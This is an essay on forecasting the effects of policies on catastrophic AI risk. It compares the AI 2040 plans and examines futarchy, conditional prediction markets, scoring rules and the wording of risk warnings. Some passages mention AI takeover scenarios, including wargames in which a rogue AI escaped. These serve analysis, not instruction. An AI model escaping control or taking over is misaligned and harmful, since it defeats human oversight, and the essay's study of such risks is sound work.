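Three bad endings in ten games provide little support for the estimates because the sample is so small. Even if the games were a fair random sample of real futures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. They aren't a fair sample, because the person playing the AI often decides whether it is misaligned. Although the exercises can show how officials might respond to a dangerous AI, they don't measure how likely an AI is to be dangerous.

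In three or four games, countries agreed to shut down AI development and restart it safely only because a rogue AI had escaped, and the players ran out of time before seeing the outcome. If real governments act only once they are frightened, they will tend to adopt Plan A in the more dangerous futures, so the risk in futures with the plan may differ from the risk if governments adopted it today.

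### Asking people who didn't write the plan

The people who estimated the effects of Plan A also wrote it and recommend it. They don't seem to have exaggerated its prospects, since they give it a small chance of happening and a substantial chance of failing. But they share assumptions that favour it, especially that AI could go from automating research to superintelligence in about a year. Someone who expected that to take twenty years would see much less danger in Plan D and less benefit in a treaty. Lifland is "very much not confident" in his exact estimates, but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. A larger panel that included people who reject the shared assumptions would test that ranking better.

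The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, ran a panel of this kind on a narrower question in 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records about the yearly risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. Among the experts, the median answers were:

| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.3% |
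| AI matches a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI is that capable, but developers protect their models against misuse and suppliers must screen orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards cut the estimated risk from 1.5% to 0.4%, which removes most of the risk that more capable AI adds. Comparing 0.4% with the starting estimate of 0.3% would make them look useless or even harmful, because the starting estimate doesn't assume such capable AI. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests in 2025 found that an existing model already had, so 1.5% became the relevant estimate of the risk without safeguards.

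This design improves on the *AI 2040* comparison because the panel is much larger, its members didn't write the policy, and screening DNA orders is easier to picture than a treaty on superintelligence. Biosecurity experts may still tend to favour biosecurity measures, so it helps to ask general forecasters as well.

The difference between two medians isn't always the effect that the median person expects. Suppose that three experts put a risk at 1%, 2% and 9% without a policy. The first two think the policy would change nothing, and the third thinks it would remove the risk. The median falls from 2% to 1%, which suggests that the policy halves the risk, although two of the three experts expect it to have no effect. Medians can also fail the coherence check when every individual's forecasts pass it. Researchers can avoid both problems by calculating the effect and total implied by each person's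 forecasts before summarising the group.

### One label, several policies

Risk estimates for "Plan A" are comparable only if they refer to the same plan. Greenblatt's 2025 table put the risk at 7% for a Plan A with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In 2026, *AI 2040* gave individual estimates of 19% or more for a plan with the same name. Forecasters might have become more pessimistic about AI, but the plans also differ. Under the newer plan, Lifland expects about six years between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over, and his estimates include botched attempts at the plan.

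The recommended plan has also been changing. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same. Hamamoto reports that the team published tentative proposals for domestic rules in August. A government that followed this advice would start with something like C+ and might later move to Plan A. The table has no row for that path, and including it under both plans would count the same future twice. Each row should describe a sequence of decisions, with a rule for which row applies if a government changes course.

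Timing matters just as much. Lifland's table assumes that each plan starts in early 2029, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there is a 50% chance of AI research being fully automated by the end of 2028. On that view, Plan A might start too late in half of all futures. If it then worked no better than Plan D, the risk under Plan A would be

0.5 × 28% + 0.5 × 75% ≈ 52%

instead of 28%. The assumption that a late plan achieves nothing is harsh, but even a milder one would remove a good part of Plan A's advantage. Kokotajlo gives the danger of running out of time as a reason to begin with domestic rules.

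### Scoring the branch that happens

At most one of these plans will happen, so nobody will ever be able to check most of the table. Even if governments adopt Plan A and avoid a takeover, that result will hardly favour one author over another, because all of them gave it between 70% and 81%. Humans keeping control in a race under Plan D would be more informative. It would favour Greenblatt over Kokotajlo by 5.5 to 1, since they gave it 55% and 10%. If AI took over, people might not survive to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

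The epidemic estimates have a similar problem because the event is so rare. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 86% if the yearly risk were 1.5%, and about 96% if it were 0.4%. A decade without one would therefore be only weak evidence about whether the safeguards had reduced the risk.

Forecasters can add predictions that people can check sooner. Lifland expects the step from automated coding to AI capable of taking over to last about a year under Plan D, a year and a half under C+ and six years under Plan A. Under Plan A, each country is also supposed to be confident within a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. If inspectors couldn't account for 10% of the chips, forecasters would need to raise their risk estimate for Plan A long before anyone knew the outcome.

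## Can prediction markets show what a policy would do?

Five people made the estimates for Plan A and its rivals, and all five helped write the plan. A prediction market can draw on far more people, and the ones who are wrong lose money. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests they think the event is about 30% likely. Somebody who wants to find out what a policy would do can open a conditional market, in which bets stand only if the policy goes ahead.

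Suppose a trader pays 20 cents for a contract on the harm in the earlier examples. If the law passes, the contract pays $1 if the harm occurs and nothing if it doesn't. If the law fails, the trader gets the 20 cents back. Because of the refund, only the futures in which the law passes matter to the trader. Anyone who thinks the harm is more than 20% likely in those futures will want to buy, which pushes the price up. A second market refunds its bets if the law passes, and the two prices together look like a policy-conditional forecast.

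In *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, the economist Robin Hanson builds the same prices from simpler contracts. One pays $1 if the United States moves its troops, and another pays $1 if it moves them and a war follows. If the first costs 50 cents and the second costs 10 cents, traders put the chance of war at 20% if the troops move.

Hanson first proposed using such prices to guide decisions in 1999, and later called their use in government futarchy. Voters would still choose the goals. Their representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps GDP adjusted for health, leisure and the environment, and traders would bet on how each proposal would affect it. Under the basic rule in Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when a betting market "clearly estimates" that it would increase expected national welfare.

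The case for futarchy is that governments often adopt bad policies even though somebody knew better, and that markets are good at gathering what people know. Hanson cites markets that predicted American elections better than opinion polls and printer sales better than Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts. But the printer markets did not have to predict what would happen under a sales plan that the company rejected.

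### How a helpful law can look harmful

Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or mild, and a law would halve the risk of harm in either case. Ministers have secret intelligence about which world they are in, and they usually pass the law only if it is the dangerous one.

| | Dangerous world | Mild world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the law | 60% | 10% |
| Risk with the law | 30% | 5% |
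| Chance that the government passes the law | 90% | 10% |

Traders don't have the intelligence, but they know how ministers behave. If the law passes, they can infer that the world is 90% likely to be dangerous. If it fails, the world is 90% likely to be mild. The conditional prices should therefore be

P(harm | law) = 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5%

P(harm | no law) = 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

The law lowers the risk of harm by 17.5 percentage points, although it appears to raise it by 12.5. Its causal effect is the difference it makes when everything else at the moment of decision stays the same, including which world it is. Averaged over the two worlds, the risk is 35% without the law and 17.5% with it. Statisticians write these two figures as P(harm | do(no law)) and P(harm | do(law)), to distinguish making something happen from learning that it has happened.

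The traders are right that harm follows in 27.5% of the cases where the law passes and 15% of those where it fails. But the 15% covers only cases where ministers saw little reason to act, whereas a no-intervention forecast used as a warning has to describe what would happen if they didn't act in the other cases either.

*Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, discusses a real example that used play money. Traders gave an 18% chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and the prices implied a 5.4% chance if it didn't. The no-fly zone might have caused most of that difference by bringing NATO and Russian aircraft into conflict. But declaring one would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and aggressive leaders might have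 sent tanks as well. The two prices don't show how much of the difference comes from the no-fly zone itself and how much from what declaring it would have revealed about NATO's leaders.

The outcome can also influence the decision. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a climate treaty, emissions will tend to be higher in futures with a treaty, even if the treaty has no effect on them. Betting on a decision next month and an outcome years later mostly removes this problem. That timing doesn't help with the law, because the intelligence exists before the vote.

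Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which a company's board must decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. The board knows more than the traders, and the conditional prices point to keeping the executive even though the traders' own information points to dismissal. Hanson chose the numbers to produce the worst case, and reports that the problem is rare across other correlations between the share's value if the executive stays and its value if the executive leaves. This is less reassuring for disaster forecasts. Governments usually act against a danger because they have reason to think it is serious, so the bias will tend to make protective policies look useless or harmful.

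### Does it help to let the market decide?

An obvious fix is to base the decision on market prices instead of leaving it to ministers. Suppose the law passes if and only if the market shows a lower risk with it, and nobody learns anything new before the decision. Traders then can't infer which world they are in from the law's passing, and prices of 17.5% with the law and 35% without it would be correct.

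Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that prediction markets can't, in general, show what a policy would do. In the post's example, a market chooses between two coins. The coin with the higher price gets tossed, its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and all bets on the other coin are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads.

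Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B if other people are likely to find out before the market closes whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If they learn that it always lands heads, its price rises and the trader profits because the contract pays $1. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price collapses, but the trader gets a refund and loses nothing.

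One reader of the post objected that this logic fails once a trader's own bids could determine which coin is tossed. If nobody learns anything about coin B and traders push its price to 61 cents, coin B is tossed and those traders lose an average of 2 cents per contract. The reader concluded that prices for unlikely options may be wrong, but that this argument alone doesn't show that the market picks the wrong option.

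Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, set up the market to see what would happen. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the site, reports that coin B soon reached 90%. Traders were due to learn coin B's true nature 24 hours before the close, so they were responding sensibly to the rules. Anyone who followed the final prices, which reflected that information, would have chosen well, but someone who acted on the earlier prices might not have.

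Dynomight then proposed a version that can go wrong at the close too. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that somebody reveals coin B's nature, so either event is equally likely to come first. If coin B is trading above coin A, its fair price U satisfies

U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U)

If the market closes with no revelation, coin B is tossed and has a 59% chance of heads. If there is a revelation, the contract is worth $1 when coin B turns out to be all heads, and the trader recovers the price paid, U, when it is all tails. Setting U equal to the contract's expected value gives about 74 cents. The market therefore picks the worse coin whenever it closes with no revelation, which is half the time.

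Choosing a 59% coin over a 60% coin hardly matters, but the same rules would also lead to choosing much worse coins. A trick coin with only a 45% chance of being all heads would sell for about 62 cents and be chosen over coin A.

### Hanson's repairs

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. But the bias arises only when information comes out after traders set a price and somebody then uses that information to decide. Hanson had been warning about this since 1999 and thinks real markets can avoid it.

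Several proposed repairs aim to make prices reflect the information that the decision will depend on. Officials with private information can trade, which moves prices towards what they know. The government can announce exactly when it will decide and measure prices over a short period just before. If it doesn't know when it will want to decide, it can hold a market at each possible moment and include "wait" as an option. In Dynomight's second version, traders would then choose between coin A, coin B and waiting another day, with no time for news to arrive between the price and the choice.

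Other fixes leave part of the decision to chance. Dynomight suggested in a 2022 post that the government roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the government does what it likes, including following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides whether to adopt the policy. Traders are then predicting the result of a randomised experiment, because they can win or lose only when the coin decides.

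Hanson prefers to reject at random about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise accept, since failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. One reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the random rejection. In the example of the law, they would. If ministers still decide based on their intelligence and 5% of the laws they choose are rejected at random, the price of harm without the law rises only from 15% to about 17%, because most cases without the law are still mild ones in which ministers chose not to pass it. If the "no law" bets stand only when the law was rejected at random, the price is 55%.

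| How the government decides | Price of harm with the law | Price of harm without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers use secret intelligence | 27.5% | 15% |
| The market decides and nobody has intelligence | 17.5% | 35% |
| Officials trade on their intelligence, in a dangerous world | 30% | 60% |
| Officials trade on their intelligence, in a mild world | 5% | 10% |
| Bets stand only if a coin toss decides | 17.5% | 35% |
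| "No law" bets stand only if chance blocks a law that ministers chose | 27.5% | 55% |

Every arrangement after the first correctly shows that the law halves the risk. Their figures differ because they describe different futures. The last row gives the law's effect in the cases where ministers would want it, and most of those cases are dangerous.

I think Hanson is right that the flaw isn't fatal in principle, but the conditions are hard to meet for the decisions that matter most. A town council could bind itself to a market price when choosing a parking scheme. A government facing a possible war or pandemic would want to keep a veto in case it learned something alarming, and traders who expected it to use the veto would again allow for that in their prices. Random decisions have a drawback too, and Dynomight hopes that NATO will never randomise one about a no-fly zone. In the example with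 Dynomight's die, the government would lose a useful law by chance in one decision out of 40, which adds about 0.4 percentage points to the average risk.

A very close vote can sometimes substitute for deliberate randomisation, because the result is nearly a matter of luck. Hanson has therefore suggested election markets that cancel all bets unless the vote is very close. The same could work for a law that passes or fails by a vote or two. But a narrow result can have effects of its own, for example if the losing side refuses to accept it.

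### Paying for forecasts about the option nobody chose

When a decision is based on market prices, the market refunds every bet on the rejected option, so nobody loses money by getting that option wrong. An industry that wants to stop the law can buy contracts that pay out if the law passes and harm follows, pushing up their price until the law looks dangerous. If the law then fails, the industry gets all its money back. Other traders can sell to it at the inflated price, but they earn nothing unless they push the price down far enough for the law to pass. In an ordinary market, they would eventually take the industry's money wherever the price ended up.

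An expert with no interest in the policy can also have a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert earns an expected score of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

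Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in 2010. They studied a decision-maker who always takes the option that looks best, and showed that a single expert can have an incentive to reveal which option that is. They also showed that no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy for each expert in a market used by such a decision-maker.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extended the result by proving that a market can strictly reward honest forecasts of every option if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. If two experts disagree only about an option that has no chance, any given report earns both of them the same expected score, so no scoring rule can make each one strictly prefer to report their own belief. Dynomight's 2025 post proves something similar for refunds.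 Traders who agree about the cases where a market goes ahead will bid the same amount, even if they disagree about the cases where it refunds them, and no change to the payouts can prevent this.

If every option has a chance of being chosen, dividing each score by the probability of the chosen option fixes the problem. Suppose the government has a 95% chance of passing the law and a 5% chance of not passing it. The market multiplies scores for the "no law" forecast by 20, which offsets using them only one time in 20. An expert then gains nothing from influencing the decision.

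The size of the payments is a problem. A government willing to give up the law only once in 1,000 decisions would have to multiply those scores by 1,000, so a market that would normally risk $10,000 might have to risk $10 million. The worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance of giving up the law falls towards zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party, but the government still has to carry out the unwanted decision when it is randomly selected.

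### Asking for a recommendation instead

A government that only wants to know what to do can avoid randomising by asking one expert for a recommendation, but it still has to choose the reward carefully. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that paying for accuracy with the Brier score can lead the expert to recommend a bad policy. Suppose the best policy has an even chance of success and another is certain to fail. In the paper's version of the score, where higher is better, an honest forecast earns an average of 0.5 for the best policy and 1 for the other. The expert will recommend the policy that is certain to fail because its outcome is easier to predict.

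They prove that a scheme that never rewards bad advice is equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the outcome. For the law, each share might pay $1 if no harm occurs. An expert who expects a 17.5% risk with the law and 35% without it values a share at 82.5 cents if the law passes and 65 cents if it doesn't. The expert therefore has a reason to recommend the law. If the government offers shares at a range of prices, the expert will buy those that cost up to 82.5 cents, which reveals how likely the expert thinks harm is if the government follows the recommendation. With several experts, the government shouldn't let anyone bet against the shares, since that person would profit from bad advice.

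The government gets a good recommendation and an honest estimate of the risk if it follows that recommendation. But nothing rewards the expert for correctly stating the 35% risk without the law, so the government doesn't get an honest estimate of that risk, which is awkward for a legislature that has to explain to voters why it acted.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* offers another way around Othman and Sandholm's result, using at least two experts. Each expert's reward depends on doing better than the others, so an expert gains nothing by pushing the government towards an easily predicted policy, because everyone's forecast becomes more accurate. The government takes the policy with the most favourable forecast from any expert. Hudson proves that in equilibrium, when no expert can do better by changing their report, this selects the best policy without randomising.

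Chen and colleagues assume that experts care which policy the government adopts only because it affects their score, but many experts on dangerous technologies care very much about the policy itself. The decision-maker also has to know which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) points out that someone who forgets an important consequence of a rejected policy may never find out, because nobody sees what that policy would have done.

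### What people have tried

Most experiments have been small. After the coin market, a Manifold user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against the site. Tumbles fixed each move in advance, traders bet on which reply would win the match, and the site played the reply with the highest price. The traders won 4–3. A player choosing at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is little evidence about futarchy, except that the procedure can be used to play a full match.

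*0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* reports a test that came closer to policy. The author opened markets on randomised experiments they might run on themselves, then ran two of the experiments, on vitamin D and on the Pomodoro method of dividing work into short sessions. The markets' log scores were −0.333 and −0.326, where a perfect forecast scores 0. Because the experiments were randomised, these markets were at least predicting causal effects, but the author admits that drawing conclusions from two results is very bad statistical practice.

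Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of trading, also has paired conditional questions, and cancels the one whose condition isn't met. Even an excellent record on such questions wouldn't show that the site can measure the effects of policy. In the two-world example, forecasts of 27.5% and 15% would earn the best possible scores in the long run but rank the two policies in the wrong order. To show that it can measure policy effects, a site would need to score its forecasts against randomised trials, as the self-experimenter did.

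Dynomight proposes doing this on a large scale. A wealthy funder would collect 100 proposals for expensive trials, open a market on the result of each, and run five trials chosen at random to settle the bets on them. The funder would refund the bets in the other 95 markets and use those markets' prices to choose ten more trials. Randomising is much easier to accept here than in a war, since a funder already has to turn down most proposals.

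Some cryptocurrency organisations do use conditional markets to make decisions, and MetaDAO is the best known. Traders compare what the organisation's token would be worth if a proposal passed and if it failed. This avoids a long wait, because the token has a market price immediately after the decision. But the price is only what traders think the token is worth, and *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for someone to make their own proposal look valuable without creating that value. The defences it proposes need human reviewers, so the market can't govern entirely by itself. Hanson reports that interest and activity have risen a lot lately, but *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* concludes that the idea has not seen much practical use.

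### Bets that pay late or never

A bet on a token's price can be settled tomorrow, but the effects of a climate law or an AI treaty might take decades to appear. In *Hewitt on Futarchy*, Hanson quotes the critic Paul Hewitt, who asks whether a market on welfare 20 years ahead can be accurate at the time the government has to decide, and not just shortly before the bets pay out.

Interest rates are one reason to doubt the prices in conditional markets. The Manifold newsletter describes a hypothetical trader who sees a conditional contract selling for 50 cents and thinks it should cost 80. The condition has an even chance of failing, in which case the trader gets a refund, so the average return is 65 cents, a gain of 30%. A savings account paying 4% a year would earn 22% in five years and 32% in seven. The bet is therefore barely worth making over five years and not worth making over seven,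 even if the trader is right that the price is 30 cents too low.

The problem is much worse over 20 years. A trader who was certain that the contract would pay $1 if the condition was met would still gain only 50% on average, compared with 119% from the savings account, so nobody would have a financial reason to correct the price. The exchange could remove most of this disadvantage by investing the stakes and paying traders the returns, but it would still have to persuade people to tie up their money for 20 years in a bet that may end in a refund.

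Commercial exchanges have little reason to run markets on what a policy would do. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* lists questions about the American operation in Venezuela that would be useful to answer, such as whether it will weaken international law. Some are long-term, some are conditional and some are hard to settle. Alexander thinks these problems have potential solutions, but that exchanges can make far more money from sports betting.

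No interest rate or subsidy would make a prediction market on human extinction informative. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless, since nobody would be left to collect. One that pays $1 if humanity survives is worth almost the full dollar even to somebody who expects extinction, because if humanity died out, they couldn't have spent the money anyway. The prices would therefore imply a risk close to zero with or without the law, whatever traders believed. A disaster that killed a tenth of the population would leave people to collect, but it might close the exchange or make the money worthless.

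Traders could bet on something that happens sooner, such as the chip inspections under Plan A, and these bets would pay out on time. But somebody would still have to estimate how much a failed inspection raises the risk of catastrophe, and that estimate would rely on the same kind of expert judgement the market was supposed to replace.

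## How should a no-intervention forecast be worded and used?

Markets can't price the worst disasters, so officials will mostly depend on experts' published estimates, and the wording affects how people use them. For the law in the earlier examples, a forecaster could write "there is a 30% chance of disaster" or "there is a 30% chance of disaster unless the law passes". Schubert suspected that the first wording frightens people more, because everyone expects somebody to act on a warning.

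A forecaster who leaves out the condition "if no law passes" loses credibility when the warning works. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the forecaster is honest, and the risk is 30% without the law and 5% with it, or is an alarmist who says 30% when the risk is 5% either way. The law passes and no disaster happens. A reader who took the 30% as a plain prediction thinks this result was 70% likely if the forecaster is honest and 95% likely if not, so the chance that the forecaster is honest falls from 50% to 42%. After five successful warnings like this, it is down to 18%. A reader who saw the condition knows that disaster was only 5% likely once the law had passed, whether or not the forecaster is honest, and has no reason to trust the forecaster less.

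### What experiments show about wording

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly about health. In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also got a campus map showing the health centre, with the times when injections were available. The more frightening booklets changed students' attitudes but made little difference to whether they got the injection. About 28% of students with the map got the injection, compared with 3% of those without it.

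In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on messages warning of a threat, covering about 27,000 people. The messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The shift was roughly twice as large when the messages told people they could do something about the threat as when they didn't.

Leaving out the remedy can backfire. In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students articles about global warming that differed only in their endings, which described either catastrophe or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is just, the catastrophic ending increased scepticism about global warming.

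So adding "unless the law passes" may weaken a forecast's persuasive effect less than Schubert feared, because readers learn what would help. The evidence is indirect. A student can visit a health centre without anyone else's agreement, which isn't true of passing a law, and none of these experiments tested whether people relax because they expect somebody else to act.

Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, told a panel that phrases like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms in 24 countries and found that people read them as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the words reduced this error.

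Including probabilities may also help people keep using forecasts after false alarms. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants repeatedly decided whether to pay for salting roads before a possible frost. Modest changes in the false-alarm rate had little effect on whether they followed the advice, but they followed it more often and made better decisions when it included the probability of frost.

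No published experiment on AI forecasts seems to vary how the condition is stated and measure how readers respond. In a useful one, some readers would see only "30%", others "30% unless the law passes", and others the risks with and without the law. They would all then learn that the law had passed and the predicted event had not happened, and say how much they trusted the forecaster.

The evidence so far is anecdotal. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", Fortune (2026) asked, "So what do we do about it?" *AI 2040* had offered an answer two months earlier, and Axios' *First look* (2026) described its proposals for slower research and more openness from AI laboratories. We can't tell from two news stories which warning persuaded more people.

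### How "most likely" became a retreat

*AI 2027* had a different problem with wording. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had delayed his predicted date for the end of the world. The Guardian's story, which also ran as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said he had "rolled back his timeline". It contrasted the original date of 2027 for autonomous coding by AI with new dates of the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) said that he and his coauthors "are going back on their predictions". It also said that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, but in the scenario AI doesn't kill anyone until about three years after that.

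Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, but by much less than these stories suggested. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) identifies two errors in the comparison.

One was to compare different statistics. The year 2027 was the mode, the most likely year. The new dates came from a model with every input set to its median, the value that is equally likely to be too high or too low. A forecast of when AI will arrive usually has a later median than mode, because AI can't arrive in the past but could take decades longer than expected. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, reports that the forecasts for AI on Metaculus and Manifold both had a mode around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031. A journalist who quoted the mode one month and the median the next would have reported a delay of more than three years, even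 if nobody had changed their mind.

A model run with median inputs doesn't always give the median date either. Suppose a project has two stages, and each independently takes one year with 60% probability and ten years with 40%. The median for each stage is one year, so the model gives a total of two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and the median total is 11 years.

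The newspapers also attributed the results to the wrong person. The project's website showed results based on Eli Lifland's inputs by default, and Lifland told AXRP that journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo even though Lifland's name was right next to the graphs. Lifland expected slower progress than Kokotajlo did. At the time, his median for fully automated coding was early 2032, while Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

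The change is much smaller when comparing the same person's median for the same milestone, which here is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last column applies the shift of about a year and a half from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Median date | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | about mid-2029 |
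| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | about mid-2033 |

Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about two and a half years later because AI was advancing more slowly than in the scenario. By April, more than half of that change had reversed. A reader who saw only that doom had been "delayed" might have thought that government action had caused the delay.

The original *AI 2027* scenario had a footnote saying that it depicted "something like our mode" and that the authors' medians were later. The Guardian's reporter had evidently seen something similar, because the story mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some authors expected longer. But the stories were about an update the project published on 31 December 2025, and the authors concede that they hadn't prominently reported either the old medians or the new mode.

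A line like this at the top of the update would have prevented the mistake: "Kokotajlo's 50% date for AI that matches top experts: December 2030 (April 2025: 2028)." It includes the person, the milestone, the statistic and the earlier figure that a journalist needs for comparison. The title was harder to fix, and Lifland thinks that putting 2027 in it contributed to readers' focus on that exact year, much as the label "business as usual" shaped how people read RCP8.5.

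### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Carefully labelling a forecast as "no-intervention" helps little if the number is a guess. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the chance of AI "doom" from 10–20% to 99.99%, and notes that some people use the word to mean extinction and others to mean the loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, who gave the 10–20% estimate, said anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

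The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such figures. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they start from a principle about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom has to justify doing so to them, so it needs to explain where its probabilities came from. They consider three possible sources:

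1. Past cases. Insurers use records of similar drivers to estimate the risk of a car accident, but nothing resembles human extinction caused by AI.
2. A reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts depends on size. There is no such theory for how AI will develop or how people will govern it.
3. Personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecasting expert gave 0.38%. Months of debate, with payments for persuading others, changed few minds.

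Track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. If each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, telling them apart with confidence takes about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

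Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same 1,000 questions about rare events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five of the events would happen. The second forecaster would have predicted ten, which would be fairly good evidence that they exaggerate. That wouldn't show who is right about AI, because skill at forecasting floods or coups might not carry over to it.

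Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase the risk.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. A decision not to act depends on an estimate too. In the earlier example, the law costs $10 billion and the harm would cost $100 billion, so the law is worth passing if it cuts the risk by more than 10 percentage points. Legislators who reject it because it isn't worth the money are implicitly assuming a smaller reduction. Another reader pointed out that restrictions on AI could also have enormous costs, which belong in the same calculation.

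Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, and it might justify rejecting a ban on open AI models while the evidence is weak. But it doesn't show that the risk is low or that restrictions would increase it. They left that argument to a later essay.

Malcolm Sharpe commented on the essay in the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He argued that policymakers need to know what an intervention would change, and that they can't learn this from an overall probability of doom. If astronomers were certain that governments would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the overall risk would be close to zero, but someone would still need to deflect the asteroids.

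Sharpe thought that AI made this worse, because there is no clear baseline without safety work. Companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, since customers want products that do what they ask. He concluded that the probabilistic approach was "entirely useless" for AI. This goes too far, because the baseline doesn't have to be a world with no safety work. For an official considering a licensing law, the baseline can be what companies would do without the law, including safety work to please customers.

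Asking about the effect of a policy doesn't make the estimates more reliable, however, because the risk of takeover with a treaty is as much a matter of judgement as the risk without one. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single figure for doom shouldn't settle a policy debate, but their argument is weaker against a forecast whose parts people can examine. A critic can dispute how much a treaty would help, and inspectors can check some of the treaty's expected effects within a year or two.

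### What to publish with the number

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by publishing six things:

1. The outcome, the statistic and whose estimate it is. "AI by 2030" could be a mode or a median, for any of several milestones.
2. The policy assumption, with a date after which any policy counts as new.
3. The outcome with and without the proposed action, with everything else the same. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official on the Harvard Kennedy School panel, judges disaster management by this difference: 4,000 deaths are a success if there would otherwise have been 100,000.
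4. The probability of the action, and of any other response that would change the outcome much. Readers need this to avoid counting a policy's effect twice.
5. Which figure is the prediction. The others are forecasts of what would happen under some condition.
6. How each figure will be scored, and what would make it void.

The headline version can be much shorter, as long as the condition is in the same sentence as the number. For the law, it could read, "The risk is 30% without the law and 5% with it. The law will probably pass, so we put the overall risk at 10%."

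### A real forecast, filled in

In August 2026 Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that AI would take over coding by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035. The project's model had given 70% and nearly 90%, which Halstead thought too confident. The milestone is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This forecast meets part of the standard:

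| What the standard requires | What the update gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, statistic and person | All three | A test that outsiders could apply, since no company is likely to make this choice openly |
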